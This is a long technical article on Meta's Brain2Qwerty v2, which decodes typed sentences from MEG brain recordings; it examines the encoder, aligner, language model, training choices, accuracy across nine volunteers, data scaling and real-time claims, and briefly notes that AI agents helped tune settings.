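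Myovox gives some idea of how much using the whole sentence matters. Madishetty replaced a network that used only past and present signal with a conformer that used signal from the whole sentence, and the word error rate fell from 41% to 26%. The two networks differed in other ways too, so the later signal may not account for all of the improvement. A decoder that uses the whole sentence also has to wait until the sentence is finished.

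### Learning without keystroke times

The v1 decoder was trained on one window of signal per keystroke, each labeled with its letter. For v2, each training example paired a few seconds of signal with a sentence, so the encoder had to learn which part of the signal belonged to which letter. The researchers trained it with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method from speech recognition, where the same problem arises in matching sounds to letters.

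With CTC, the encoder divides the recording into short time steps. At each step it gives a probability to every character and to a "blank", which means that no new character appears there. Merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks turns the steps into text, so the sequence r, r, blank, o, a, d becomes "road". Double letters need a blank between them, or "allowed" would come out as "alowed".

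Suppose a volunteer types "road" and the recording has just five time steps. An encoder partway through training might produce these invented probabilities:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| blank | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Four letters have to fill five steps, so there is one step to spare. Either one of the four letters lasts for two steps (rroad, rooad, roaad, roadd) or there is a blank in one of five places (–road, r–oad, ro–ad, roa–d, road–). That makes nine possible alignments. The probability of each is the product of its five entries in the table. For "rooad" it is

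0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.108

CTC adds up all nine, which gives 0.377, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

**CTC loss** = −ln(sum of the probabilities of all alignments that produce the correct text) = −ln(0.377) ≈ 0.97

Training adjusts the encoder to lower this number. At step 2, alignments with an "o" make up 52% of the total of 0.377, those with an "r" 27%, and those with a blank 21%. The encoder gave "o" a probability of only 0.4, so training raises it towards 0.52 and lowers the other two. This doesn't require a record of when the volunteer pressed O, because the order of the letters rules out most alignments and the encoder's current probabilities determine how much weight each of the rest gets.

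At first those probabilities are close to random, and the encoder has only the order of the letters to guide it. The volunteers typed "o" many thousands of times, in different words and positions. The brain activity linked to pressing that key recurs each time, while unrelated activity varies, so the encoder gradually learns which pattern goes with the letter. A real sentence has far too many alignments to list, so CTC software adds up their probabilities by working through the recording one step at a time.

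One drawback of this freedom is that the v2 encoder, unlike the v1 decoder, can skip letters or add extra ones. Another is that CTC treats the choice at each step as independent of the others once the encoder has processed the signal, so nothing forces the letters to form real words.

The blank can also get too much probability. In the muscle recordings, its probability reached about 0.92, which left little for actual letters. Madishetty subtracted a fixed penalty from the blank's score when producing text, and the word error rate on 200 sentences fell from 78% to 61% without further training. Anyone who retrains the v2 encoder from the public code should probably check this setting early.

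It is less clear whether the encoder was trained to produce the original sentence or the text actually typed when a volunteer made a typing error. The v1 decoder was trained on the intended letters, whereas an encoder trained on the typed text would match the finger movements more closely. InfoQ reports that v2 can correct its users' typing errors, which is consistent with training on the original sentence, but the language model could also make those corrections.

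### From characters to words

The aligner passes the encoder's character embeddings through a plain neural network. It then cuts the sequence wherever the encoder predicted a space and averages the embeddings in each piece. The sentence about cars becomes seven word embeddings, provided the encoder found all six spaces. If the encoder missed the last space, the aligner would average "this" and "road" into a single embedding that matched neither word well.

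A plain average ignores order, so "not" and "ton" would have the same average if each letter always had the same embedding. But the conformer's embeddings depend on the surrounding signal, so the average should keep some information about order.

In training, the aligner learns to make each word embedding similar to the one that Qwen3 already has for the correct word, and less similar to Qwen3's embeddings of other words. This is a contrastive loss. *Text Without Typing* describes the goal in words only, but the most common formula for it is InfoNCE:

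**Loss** = −ln( exp(s₊ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ) )

Here s₊ is the similarity between the aligner's embedding and the correct word, and the sum runs over all candidate words k, including the correct one. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest candidates. Madishetty uses this formula for Myovox with τ = 0.1.

Suppose the aligner's embedding for "road" has a similarity of 0.6 to "road", 0.5 to "street" and 0.1 to "cars". Dividing each similarity by 0.1 and taking the exponential gives about 403, 148 and 3. The correct word's share of the total is 73%, and the loss is 0.32. If training lowers the similarity to "street" from 0.5 to 0.3, the share rises to 95%. Removing "cars" would barely change the share. Training with this loss therefore mostly separates words that the aligner is likely to confuse.

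A contrastive loss penalises the aligner when its output is similar to the wrong words, as a blurred average of many words would be. Madishetty points out that a network can do fairly well by producing such an average if the loss only rewards closeness to the right embedding.

The v2 team may have used a related formula, SigLIP, which treats every pair of embeddings as a separate yes-or-no question:

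**Loss for one pair** = ln(1 + exp(−z(s / τ + b)))

Here z is 1 if the pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and b is a constant that the network learns. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024), a preprint by v2 co-author d'Ascoli and colleagues, uses a version of this loss. With either formula, if a common word such as "the" occurs five times in a batch of training examples, the loss must not push one copy away from the other four.

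Contrastive training had already worked well with MEG. *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings* (Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) used it to match three seconds of brain activity to the speech a volunteer was hearing. The model's first choice out of 1,594 segments was correct up to 44% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for random guessing. That model could only choose from a list, whereas the v2 aligner passes its embeddings to a language model, which can write any word.

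According to *Text Without Typing*, the aligner learned the match to the correct word only when the encoder had spelled that word correctly. This keeps badly garbled signals out of its training and avoids having to work out which predicted word corresponds to which real one when the spaces are wrong. It could also be a weakness, because the aligner learned from the easier words, while its help matters most for the words the encoder gets wrong.

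### Writing the sentence

Qwen3-4B is an openly available language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with about four billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. The researchers trained it to write the correct sentence from the encoder's characters and the aligner's word embeddings. A language model normally turns its input text into embeddings first, so the aligner's embeddings can probably be added at that point. This would explain why the aligner learned to imitate Qwen3's own embeddings.

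Suppose the encoder's output is "cars are not allowed on this riad". A riad is a kind of Moroccan house, so the spelling alone doesn't reveal an error. The encoder may have assigned "o" almost the same probability as "i", but converting the output to text discards that information. The word embedding is computed from the encoder's internal numbers and may still contain it.

The researchers tested this by giving the language model only the characters. Its word error rate was then about six percentage points lower than the encoder's, according to Madishetty. The full system lowers the rate by 16 points, from 55% to 39%, so the word embeddings seem to account for about ten of those points.

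That would put the text-only language model at about 49%, behind the much simpler n-gram model from v1, which reached 43% with the same encoder. An n-gram model predicts each character from the few before it. The one in v1 worked with sequences of nine characters, according to *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required*. A four-billion-parameter model should be far better at English, but it had only the encoder's first choices, while the n-gram model could use the encoder's probabilities for every letter. That difference probably explains the result. If so, the word embeddings may help more by restoring information about uncertain letters than by conveying the meaning of words.

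Madishetty reports that the v2 researchers consider the encoder's quality the main limit on accuracy. A language model can't recover a word if the earlier networks have kept no information about it. The model's training also rewards fluent sentences, so it tends to produce one even when the signal hardly supports it.

Training the networks one after another creates another difficulty. An encoder can nearly memorise its training sentences. In Myovox it got only about 1% of the words in them wrong, compared with 26% in new ones. Its output on the training sentences therefore contains too few mistakes for a language model to learn to correct them. Madishetty split the training data in half and used an encoder trained on one half to decode the other, which gave the language model realistic errors to train on. The v2 team must have faced the same problem, but the published descriptions of v2 don't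 cover how they dealt with it.

### Adapting the language model

Retraining all four billion parameters on 22,000 sentences would be expensive, and the model might memorise the sentences. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. This method leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. A language model stores its parameters in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two narrow matrices, B and A, and uses

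**W′ = W + BA**

If W has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, it contains about 6.6 million numbers. With a rank of 16, the value used in Myovox, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 82,000 numbers, or 1.25% as many as W. All the small matrices for the whole model make up what is called an adapter.

The v2 team trained a separate adapter for each of the nine volunteers, then averaged the adapters to produce a single language model for everyone. Each adapter presumably learns some corrections that work for all the volunteers, such as restoring missing spaces, and others that reflect one person's recordings and sentences. Averaging keeps what the adapters have in common and shrinks random differences between them to about a third of their size (one over the square root of nine).

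One way to average the adapters is to average the volunteers' corrections, BA. Another is to average the B's and the A's separately and then multiply, which can give a different result. Suppose B and A are single numbers, both 1 for one volunteer and both −1 for another. Each correction is 1, so the average correction is 1. But the B's average to 0 and so do the A's, so multiplying those averages gives 0 and the correction is lost. Real adapters rarely cancel this completely, especially if they all start from the same values. Still, anyone repeating the study needs to know which method the team used, and *Text Without Typing* doesn't specify.

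### One model for nine people

Designers of brain implants have usually trained a decoder for a single user. Zhang and colleagues compared pooled training with training on each person alone. For the median volunteer, *Text Without Typing* gives a word error rate of 66.5% with individual training and 47.8% with pooled training, but it doesn't identify which stage of the system produced these figures.

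They are unlikely to describe the full system, which has an average error rate of 39%. A median of 47.8% means that five of the nine volunteers had error rates at least that high, so the other four would have to average about 28% or less to bring the overall average down to 39%. The best volunteer was at 22%, so those four would all have to be fairly close to the best, with the other five bunched around 50%. Such a wide gap between the two groups is possible but would be a strange coincidence.

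The encoder on its own is a better fit, because a few volunteers with very high error rates could easily have raised its average to 55%, that far above the median. The encoder with the n-gram model, at 43%, would also fit fairly well. The comparison therefore probably shows how much pooling helps the encoder. The benefit for finished sentences could be smaller or larger, since the language model corrects some errors with or without pooling.

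Pooling gave each volunteer's decoder nine times as much data by adding 80 hours from other people to the volunteer's own ten. But an hour of someone else's data seems to help less than an hour of the volunteer's own. *Text Without Typing* also reports that the encoder got about 50% of characters wrong with 20 hours of training data. Its word error rate was probably higher than the 66.5% that the median volunteer reached with ten hours of their own data. If the 20 hours came from several people, an hour of the volunteer's own data was more useful than two hours of the group's. The comparison is rough because one figure is a median and the other is probably an average.

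Other people's recordings can help because much of what an encoder has to learn is the same for everyone. Heartbeats and eye movements disturb all the recordings, brain activity changes in a similar order around each keystroke, and English words are spelled the same whoever types them. The pattern across the sensors varies more from person to person.

Défossez and colleagues had already trained a single model on recordings from 169 volunteers across four datasets. Each volunteer had a small layer near the start of the network that adjusted for their sensor pattern, and all volunteers shared the rest of the network. The v2 encoder may contain a similar layer for each person. If it does, a new user would need to record at least enough data to train one.

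Pooled training also makes it harder to keep the test fair. If two volunteers typed the same sentence, one recording could end up in the training set and the other in the test set. The language model could then reproduce a sentence it had learned from the other volunteer's recording. To prevent this, the researchers would have to remove each test sentence from the training data of all nine volunteers.

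### Changes made by AI agents

Every part of the system has settings that someone has to choose, such as the size of the networks and how fast they learn. Zhang and colleagues gave some of this work to three AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. Each agent worked independently and could edit the code, run an experiment, look at the error rate and try again.

The Decoder reports that they found several changes that helped for every volunteer:

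- **Label smoothing** makes the training target less absolute. Normally the model should give the correct answer a probability of 100%. With smoothing of 0.1, the target is about 90%, and the other possible answers share the rest. This discourages overconfidence, which is a particular risk when the signal is noisy and the training set is small.
- **Modality dropout** randomly withholds one type of input during training. In v2 the two types are probably the characters and the word embeddings. Qwen3 has had vast practice with text and none with brain signals, so without this change it might learn to ignore the embeddings.
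- **Shorter prompts** cut the instructions that accompany the data. After fine-tuning, a language model hardly needs to be told what its task is, and long instructions may only get in the way.

The first two are well-known techniques, so the agents' contribution was finding that they worked here. Testing ideas still takes time, because each one requires a training run.

The agents beat a standard optimisation method by a clear margin. Such a method usually searches through settings that people have listed in advance, such as different learning speeds, so it can't add modality dropout unless someone has listed it. Part of the agents' advantage may therefore come from having more options. A fair comparison would also give both the same number of training runs, and The Decoder doesn't report how many each had.

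The agents did badly when the researchers gave them an open-ended task. They rewrote large parts of the code, and most of the jobs they then ran crashed. The team concluded that human research remains critical for now. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models might do better. Meta adds in the announcement that engineers selected the final training settings by hand, so the agents only proposed candidates.

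Neither Meta nor The Decoder reports whether the agents measured their progress on sentences separate from the final test set. This matters because an agent that tries many changes will find some that look good by luck. If chance typically moves the measured word error rate by one percentage point, the best of 100 useless changes would appear to lower it by about 2.5 points. The full system's error rate is only four points lower than the n-gram version's, so a bias of that size could account for much of the difference if the researchers tuned only the full system this way.

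The changes helped all nine volunteers, which is somewhat reassuring. If the nine results are independent, a useless change has a 1 in 512 chance of appearing to help all nine. Over 100 attempts, though, the chance that at least one useless change would appear to do so is about 18%. Engineers choosing the final settings by hand could introduce the same bias if they compared options on the test sentences.

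Researchers usually guard against this by choosing settings on a third set of sentences, called a validation set. Madishetty chose every setting for Myovox on 760 validation sentences and then scored the system once on 400 others. If Zhang and colleagues did the same, the agents' search didn't bias the 39% result. Otherwise, the error rate on new sentences is probably somewhat higher than reported.

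## Accuracy across the nine volunteers

The word error rate (WER) of 39% is an average over nine people. How well it applies to new sentences depends on which sentences the team kept out of training. Neither the abstract nor Meta's announcement explains how the team chose its test sentences or how many each volunteer typed.

### The test sentences

The simplest way to make a test set is to pick sentences at random from all the recordings. The training set then includes sentences that the same volunteer typed a minute earlier or later, with the same head position and background noise. Testing on whole sessions kept out of training makes decoding harder, because head position varies between sessions, but it is closer to how someone would use the system from day to day.

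Neither method guarantees that the text is new. In their survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out that a test on new people or new recordings can still contain familiar text, whereas holding out whole stories avoids this. The equivalent for v2 would be to hold out each test sentence and any close variants for all nine people at once. The v1 team kept similar sentences together, and many of the same people worked on v2, so they probably took similar care.

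If they didn't, the effect could be substantial. Suppose one test sentence in five had also occurred in training, and the system got only 10% of the words in those sentences wrong. To produce an overall WER of 39%, the rate on the new sentences would have to be

(39% − 0.2 × 10%) / 0.8 ≈ 46%

A larger test set makes each volunteer's score more precise. Researchers often set aside about a tenth of their data for testing, which would be around 240 sentences per volunteer here. Madishetty tested Myovox on only 4% of its sentences, and the same share of the v2 data would be about 100 sentences per volunteer. If the decoder decodes about half of a volunteer's test sentences well, the margin of error on that share is roughly 6 percentage points with 240 sentences and 10 points with 100.

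### Fewer wrong words, more wrong characters

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions, the encoder alone and the encoder with the n-gram language model from v1. The Decoder gives both error rates for each. The last column below is a rough estimate of the number of character edits per word edit, assuming 4.7 characters per word including the space, as in "cars are not allowed on this road".

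| Version | WER | Character error rate (CER) | Character edits per word edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% | 2.4 |
| Encoder with v1's n-gram model | 43% | 26% | 2.8 |
| Full v2 | 39% | 31% | 3.7 |

The 43% error rate comes from running the new encoder with the old language model on the new recordings, although *Text Without Typing* presents it as the error rate of Brain2Qwerty v1. The drop from 43% to 39% is therefore the gain from replacing a much simpler language model with the aligner and Qwen3 while keeping the new encoder, and it is fairly small.

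The full system has the lowest WER but the highest CER. The estimates in the last column help explain why. When the encoder gets a word wrong, it is often off by only a letter or two. The full system gets fewer words wrong, but its wrong words typically have little in common with the correct ones.

Here are two invented outputs for the sentence about cars:

| Output | Character edits | CER | Word edits | WER |
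|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats are mot alloaed on thiz road | 4 | 12% | 4 | 57% |
| cars are not welcome on this road | 5 | 15% | 1 | 14% |

The first resembles what an encoder might produce, with single-letter errors in four words. The second resembles the output of a language model that has corrected three of those words and replaced "allowed" with "welcome", which has a similar meaning. The second is much easier to read and has one word error instead of four, but its CER is higher because changing "allowed" to "welcome" takes five character edits, compared with four in the first.

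Qwen3's training rewards correct sentences, so it rarely leaves a string like "alloaed" unchanged. If it finds the right word, both error rates fall. If it picks another wrong word, the WER stays the same, but the character error rate rises because one wrong letter becomes several. The n-gram model makes smaller, local corrections, so it lowers both rates and adds fewer wrong letters when it fails. The Decoder writes that the n-gram model rarely produces a real word, but that can't be true of its output in general, because a WER of 43% means it gets more than half of the words right.

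v2's character error rate is about the same as v1's, which was 29% to 32%. But v2 had to decode far more varied sentences without keystroke times, so this is still a considerable improvement.

Madishetty uses a language model in a more restricted way. In Myovox, earlier stages propose a list of complete candidate sentences, and the language model chooses among them. It therefore can't write an unrelated sentence, but it also can't supply a word that is missing from every candidate. Myovox had a WER of 18.5%, and a perfect choice from each list would still have left 9.3% of the words wrong. Qwen3 has no such limit in v2, which is part of the reason for the higher CER.

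### Scoring the meaning

Zhang and colleagues also report a semantic error rate, which measures how far the meaning of the output is from that of the target sentence. According to The Decoder, the full system beats both simpler versions on this measure too. The article gives neither the scores nor the formula. A common method is to have a language model turn each sentence into an embedding and then calculate

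**Semantic error** = 1 − similarity of the two embeddings

The paper may use a different formula, but a paraphrase can score well on any semantic measure even if its WER is high. "You can't drive down here" has no words in common with "cars are not allowed on this road", so its WER is 100%, although a reader would understand the meaning. The researchers consider the word and semantic scores more relevant than the CER because people need to convey meaning, not individual letters.

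That is a reasonable priority, but semantic scores can miss reversed meanings, because sentences about the same subject tend to have similar embeddings even when they contradict each other. "Cars are allowed on this road" leaves out the word "not" and reverses the meaning, yet its WER is only 14% and it would probably get a good semantic score. For someone answering a doctor's questions, a lost "not" could be more serious than a sentence of gibberish, and neither average measures how often this happens.

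### How a sentence goes wrong

The volunteer with the highest error rate typed "cars are not allowed on this road" and the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". Both sentences have seven words, and only the third word, "not", matches. The other six are substitutions, so the WER is 6/7, or 86%.

The same output has a CER of about 55%, because it takes around 18 edits to turn it into the 33-character target. Two unrelated English sentences of similar length share many letters and spaces by chance. A CER of 50% may therefore be little better than the score of an unrelated sentence, and doesn't mean that half of the message got through.

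The output is fluent, so a reader who didn't know the target would have no reason to doubt it. A reader who sees a garbled string such as "cats are mot alloaed" at least knows that something went wrong, and can often guess the word or ask again. The system could compare the final sentence with the encoder's characters and display a warning when they differ too much. This would help users decide which sentences to trust, though it wouldn't make the decoder more accurate.

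"Had she not fallen down the stairs" is slightly odd because it is only half of a conditional, which a language model generating text freely would normally finish. Qwen3 may have reproduced all or part of a training sentence because the signal contained little usable information. Searching the training sentences for it would take seconds, and if it's there, it would be worth checking how many of the other failures are also copies.

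### From the best volunteer to the worst

The best volunteer had a word error rate of 22%, which Meta reports as a word accuracy of 78%. The system decoded 28% of this person's sentences perfectly and 47% with at most one wrong word.

Zhang and colleagues reasonably round the 47% to "half" in their abstract. Meta's announcement uses "more than half", which is wrong if the more precise figure is right. Both texts use the same criterion of at most one word error, so the difference is probably loose wording. It is also within the margin of error, since 240 sentences are too few to distinguish 47% from 52%.

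More interesting is how unevenly the errors fall. If every word had the same independent 22% chance of being wrong, a seven-word sentence would be perfect with probability 0.78⁷, or about 18%, and would have exactly one error about 35% of the time. The best volunteer had more perfect sentences than that and far fewer with a single error:

| Errors in the sentence | If errors were independent | Best volunteer |
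|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 28% |
| Exactly one | 35% | 19% |
| Two or more | 48% | 53% |

The comparison assumes that every sentence has seven words, and a mixture of lengths would produce some unevenness on its own. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a language model, which can use the rest of the sentence to correct a doubtful word when most of the evidence is good. If it gets a key word wrong, though, it may change other words to fit.

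If sentences are typically seven words long, those with two or more errors average about 2.5 errors each. So even for the best volunteer, slightly more than half of the sentences have around a third of their words wrong. Some of those sentences would still be understandable.

The results are much worse for the typical volunteer, with a WER of 39%. If errors were independent, only about 3% of seven-word sentences would be decoded perfectly. Clustering of errors in certain sentences would raise that figure, perhaps severalfold, but neither Meta nor The Decoder reports how many sentences were decoded perfectly for the other eight volunteers.

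They don't give the worst volunteer's WER either, though the average sets a lower limit. If the nine scores average 39% and the best is 22%, the other eight must average

(9 × 39% − 22%) / 8 ≈ 41%

The highest WER is therefore at least 41%, and almost certainly higher. If the scores were spread evenly on both sides of the average, it would be about 56%. In v1, the highest CER in the MEG group was 2.4 times the lowest, and the same ratio would put the highest WER in v2 at around 52%. Both estimates are rough, and the second applies a ratio from one error measure to another.

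At a WER above 50%, the decoder gets more words wrong than right for that person. The Decoder lists the differences between participants among the study's open questions. They could come from the typing, the recording or the brain. A volunteer who often hits the wrong key gives the encoder less consistent examples, one who moves a lot blurs the signal, and a small head leaves a larger gap between the cortex and the sensors. It would be difficult to separate these causes statistically with nine people, but a table of each person's WER, typing accuracy and head movement might reveal an obvious one.

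The same table could show whether the full system beats the n-gram version for everyone. The four-point difference between them is small compared with the differences between people, but both versions were tested on the same volunteers, so their results can be compared person by person. An improvement of about four points for all nine would be convincing. A large improvement for three people and none for the rest would suggest that the bigger language model helps only when the encoder is already fairly accurate.

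### Where the 8% comes from

In its announcement, Meta compares v2's word accuracy of 61% with "8% word accuracy from other non-invasive methods", which it doesn't name. The 8% figure probably comes from a 2022 functional MRI (fMRI) study by Tang and colleagues, since The Decoder mentions an earlier fMRI study with a word error rate of 92% to 94%. A word error rate of 92% is the same as a word accuracy of 8%.

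Volunteers in the fMRI study listened to speech, imagined it or watched silent videos, rather than typing as in v2. Functional MRI is too slow to separate individual words, so the decoder tried to capture the gist. Matuschak, in published notes on the study, calls ordinary word error rates misleading for this reason. A good paraphrase, like "you can't drive down here" in the example above, can have a WER of 100%. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the gap, because each fMRI volunteer provided 16 hours of recordings, compared with ten per person in v2.

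A comparison with other MEG studies would at least keep the type of scanner the same. In *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) put the best reported WER for non-invasive speech decoding at 88%, or 12% word accuracy. That result came from a system that recognises heard words from brain recordings and uses a language model to choose likely sentences. The 12% accuracy is better than 8% but far below 61%.

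Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the task. Özdogan and colleagues also tried to identify which of 39 speech sounds a person was hearing. Their best method had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each sound) of 24% when they combined ten recordings of the same sound, and 64% when they combined 100. The v2 encoder gets 72% of characters right from a single typing of each sentence. The measures aren't identical, but the difference suggests that a keystroke is much easier to detect than a heard speech sound. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest in recognising heard words from MEG, also treats decoding typing and decoding speech as separate problems.

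The 61% is still an impressive result for typing, but "from 8% to 61%" doesn't measure Meta's progress between two versions of the same system. On the v2 recordings, the encoder alone reaches a word accuracy of 45%, adding the n-gram model raises it to 57%, and the full system reaches 61%. A better baseline would be the v1 decoder's word accuracy on the v2 recordings, with keystroke times supplied. For comparison, Scientific American reports a word error rate of 1.6% for the faster of the two people who typed with an implant.

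### What more recordings might do

Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy improves log-linearly with the amount of data, so each doubling of the recording time brings about the same gain. *Text Without Typing* gives two points on the curve for the encoder. Its CER was roughly 50% with 20 hours of training data and roughly 25% with 90. Between them are log₂(90/20), or about 2.17, doublings, so the gain per doubling is

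25 / 2.17 ≈ 11.5 percentage points

and the line through the two points is

**CER** = 50% − 11.5% × log₂(hours / 20)

Because the gain per doubling is constant, each additional hour helps less than the one before. Going from 20 hours to 21 lowers the CER by about 0.8 points, while going from 90 to 91 lowers it by less than 0.2.

The line reaches a CER of 10% at about 220 hours, which would be about 25 hours for each of the nine volunteers. It reaches zero at about 405 hours, which can't be right because no decoder working from a noisy signal gets every character correct. At the low end, it reaches 100% at about one hour. The straight line is therefore probably the middle of a curve that flattens at both ends, and the researchers did not have enough data to reach the bend at the high-hours end.

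Error rates in machine learning often follow a different pattern, called a power law, in which they shrink by the same factor each time the data grow by the same factor. Here the CER halved when the recording time grew 4.5-fold. A power law through the same two points leads to much higher estimates of the hours required:

| Total hours | CER on a straight line | CER on a power law |
|---|---|---|
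| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 25% | 25% |
| 220 | 10% | 17% |
| 405 | 0% | 13% |
| 660 | Impossible | 10% |

If the power law holds, reaching a CER of 5% would take around 3,000 hours of recordings, or more than 300 per volunteer. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right. The paper presumably has more, and any between 20 and 90 hours might show whether the results have already begun to depart from the power law.

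The estimates are also sensitive to rounding. The Decoder gives the encoder's final CER as 28%, not 25%. With 28%, the gain per doubling falls to about 10 points, and the straight line reaches a CER of 10% at about 310 hours, 90 hours later than with 25%.

*Text Without Typing* doesn't specify how the smaller amount of data was divided among the volunteers. It could have been 20 hours from two people, or about two hours from each of the nine. In the first case, the curve would mainly show the benefit of adding people, and in the second, the benefit of recording the same people for longer. A patient would want to know how accuracy depends on their own hours when the decoder has already learned from other people, and a curve for total hours doesn't show that.

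There is independent evidence that brain decoders can keep improving over dozens of hours of recording. Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, recorded one person for about 49 hours with 19 scalp electrodes while about 240,000 words flashed up one at a time. The decoder's ability to pick out the right word also improved log-linearly, with no sign of levelling off. This study was very different from v2, since it used silent reading, scalp electrodes and a single reader, so the agreement suggests that the trend isn't specific to the Brain2Qwerty data. Neither study recorded enough data to show where the curve flattens.

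Typing errors may limit accuracy. If the v2 volunteers made as many as those in v1, even a decoder that identified every keystroke correctly would have a CER of around 4% when scored against the intended sentences. Noise also limits accuracy, because the encoder cannot distinguish two keystrokes that produce the same sensor readings, however many examples it has seen.

Meta's announcement says that "data scaling alone" could further narrow the gap with surgical implants. The abstract suggests, more cautiously, that it could partially bridge the gap. The two figures in *Text Without Typing* support the cautious claim. They show that more recordings would very likely help, at least for a while, but they are character error rates for the encoder. The full system's WER would presumably fall too, since a better encoder gives Qwen3 better evidence, though not necessarily at the same pace.

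### Half the sensors

The researchers also tested the decoder with half of the sensors, and it performed nearly as well, according to an article in The Decoder. If the scanner was the Triux Neo, half would be about 153 of its 306 sensors. The article doesn't give the error rate, so the difference could be one percentage point or five.

The overlap between sensors makes this result less surprising. The Triux Neo has three sensors at each of 102 positions around the head. If the researchers removed half of the sensors at random, about one position in eight would lose all three, leaving around 89 positions with at least one. Neighbouring positions also pick up much of the same activity, because the magnetic field of a patch of cortex spreads over several of them. The remaining sensors would still cover the whole head, and the decoder would mostly lose repeated measurements that help average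 out noise.

Removing all the sensors from one region could have a much larger effect. In Jain's study, the decoder lost about a third of its word-level gain without the electrodes at the back and lower rear sides of the head, where much of the brain's response to written words occurs. For typing, the equivalent would be removing the sensors above the areas that control the hands. The v2 result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which half of the sensors the researchers kept and whether they retrained the decoder for the smaller set.

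The researchers see portable, room-temperature sensors as the way to clinical use, and a helmet that needs only half as many sensors would be cheaper and lighter. The test makes such a helmet more plausible, but it used recordings from a superconducting scanner. Room-temperature sensors have different noise, so a proper test would require people to type while wearing them.

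## What "real time" meant and how it was tested

Nobody has reported using Brain2Qwerty v2 to decode a volunteer's typing live, and its error rates almost certainly all come from stored recordings. Meta's descriptions can suggest otherwise. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the model works "solely from real-time magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings", and Meta announced a pipeline "capable of real-time sentence decoding". Road to VR then listed real-time decoding among the improvements in v2. But The Decoder, which draws on the paper, reports that real-time capability is still missing, and The Next Web says the system can't work in real time.

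The abstract uses "real-time" to describe the recordings, so it is compatible with the more sceptical reports. Every MEG scanner records brain activity as it happens, regardless of how the data are used later. The authors may have meant that the decoder receives only the continuous signal, without a log of keystrokes. In its announcement, Meta applies the phrase to the decoding itself, but mentions no live test and gives no figure for the delay.

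"Real time" can mean at least four things here, and v2 clearly achieves only one of them:

| Meaning | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no keystroke times | No | Yes |
| Uses no signal from after the moment it is decoding | No | Not for the final sentence; unclear for the encoder |
| Runs while the person types | No | No reported test |
| Responds fast enough for conversation | Not measured | No reported delay |

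### Decoding without keystroke times

The v2 encoder infers where each letter belongs in a continuous stretch of signal. The 39% word error rate (WER) already reflects this ability, since v2 had no keystroke times when it produced those sentences. The Decoder says this removes a key barrier to real-time use, but that the system has not yet reached that point.

The decoder may still have received some help with timing. It worked on the signal from the typing phase of each trial, so the researchers had presumably cut the recording at the start and end of the sentence. That stretch contained only typing, all from one sentence. A person using the system at home would also pause to think about what to write next. A live decoder has to recognise when nobody is typing, or Qwen3 might turn the noise into a fluent sentence. Running v2 on the breaks between trials and counting the words it produces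 would show how serious this problem is.

The Next Web wrongly reports that v2 needs keystroke times, which was a requirement of v1. It also reports that Meta calls the path to continuous decoding "uncertain", but that remark is also about v1. The article exaggerates the wait as well, saying that "a full typing session" must finish before the models produce anything. The v1 paper refers instead to a trial, which is one sentence and took 5.7 seconds to type on average. A session contained 128 trials.

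An article published after v2 was announced may still be about v1. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) appeared in late November, five months after the v2 announcement, but it covers the journal version of the v1 paper. It correctly describes that system as using half-second windows around each key press.

### Using signal from later in the sentence

A decoder that works without keystroke times may still be unable to produce text as someone types. If it uses the end of a sentence to identify the first word, it has to wait until the sentence is finished.

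Lévy and colleagues wrote of v1 that "our model does not operate in real time," and gave two reasons. The second neural network and the language model worked on whole sentences, so they could not produce any output until the trial had finished. The system also needed stretches of signal aligned to keystrokes. Version 2 removes the need for alignment, but its language model still works on whole sentences.

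In one respect, v2 may be further from live use than v1. The v1 language model scored each character using only the characters before it, so it could in principle have run during typing. The network before it could not, because it compared all the keystrokes in the sentence. In v2, the language model also needs the whole sentence, because Qwen3 receives the encoder's full output before it writes anything. This helps it correct errors. For example, it can use "road" at the end of a sentence to decide that the first word was "cars" and not "cats".

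It is less clear whether the v2 encoder also needs later signal. Its conformer could use the entire sentence or only the signal up to the current moment. Engineers build both kinds for speech recognition, and *Text Without Typing* doesn't specify which the v2 team used. Decoders that use later signal often do best when accuracy is the only goal. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) notes that the top four entries in a contest for decoding speech from brain recordings all used a network that reads the signal in both directions, which rules out decoding during speech.

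Results from v1 suggest roughly how much accuracy a decoder would lose without the rest of the sentence. V1's first network used only the half-second window around each keystroke and got 52% of correctly typed characters wrong. A second network, which compared all the windows in the sentence, reduced this to 38%. A live decoder could still use the earlier part of the sentence, so it would probably lose less than 14 percentage points.

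Decoding a single keystroke from brain signals requires very little waiting. When Lévy and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell left-hand from right-hand keystrokes, its accuracy with MEG peaked at 74%, 40 milliseconds after the key press. The v1 window ended 300 milliseconds after the key press, a delay that would be acceptable for most purposes.

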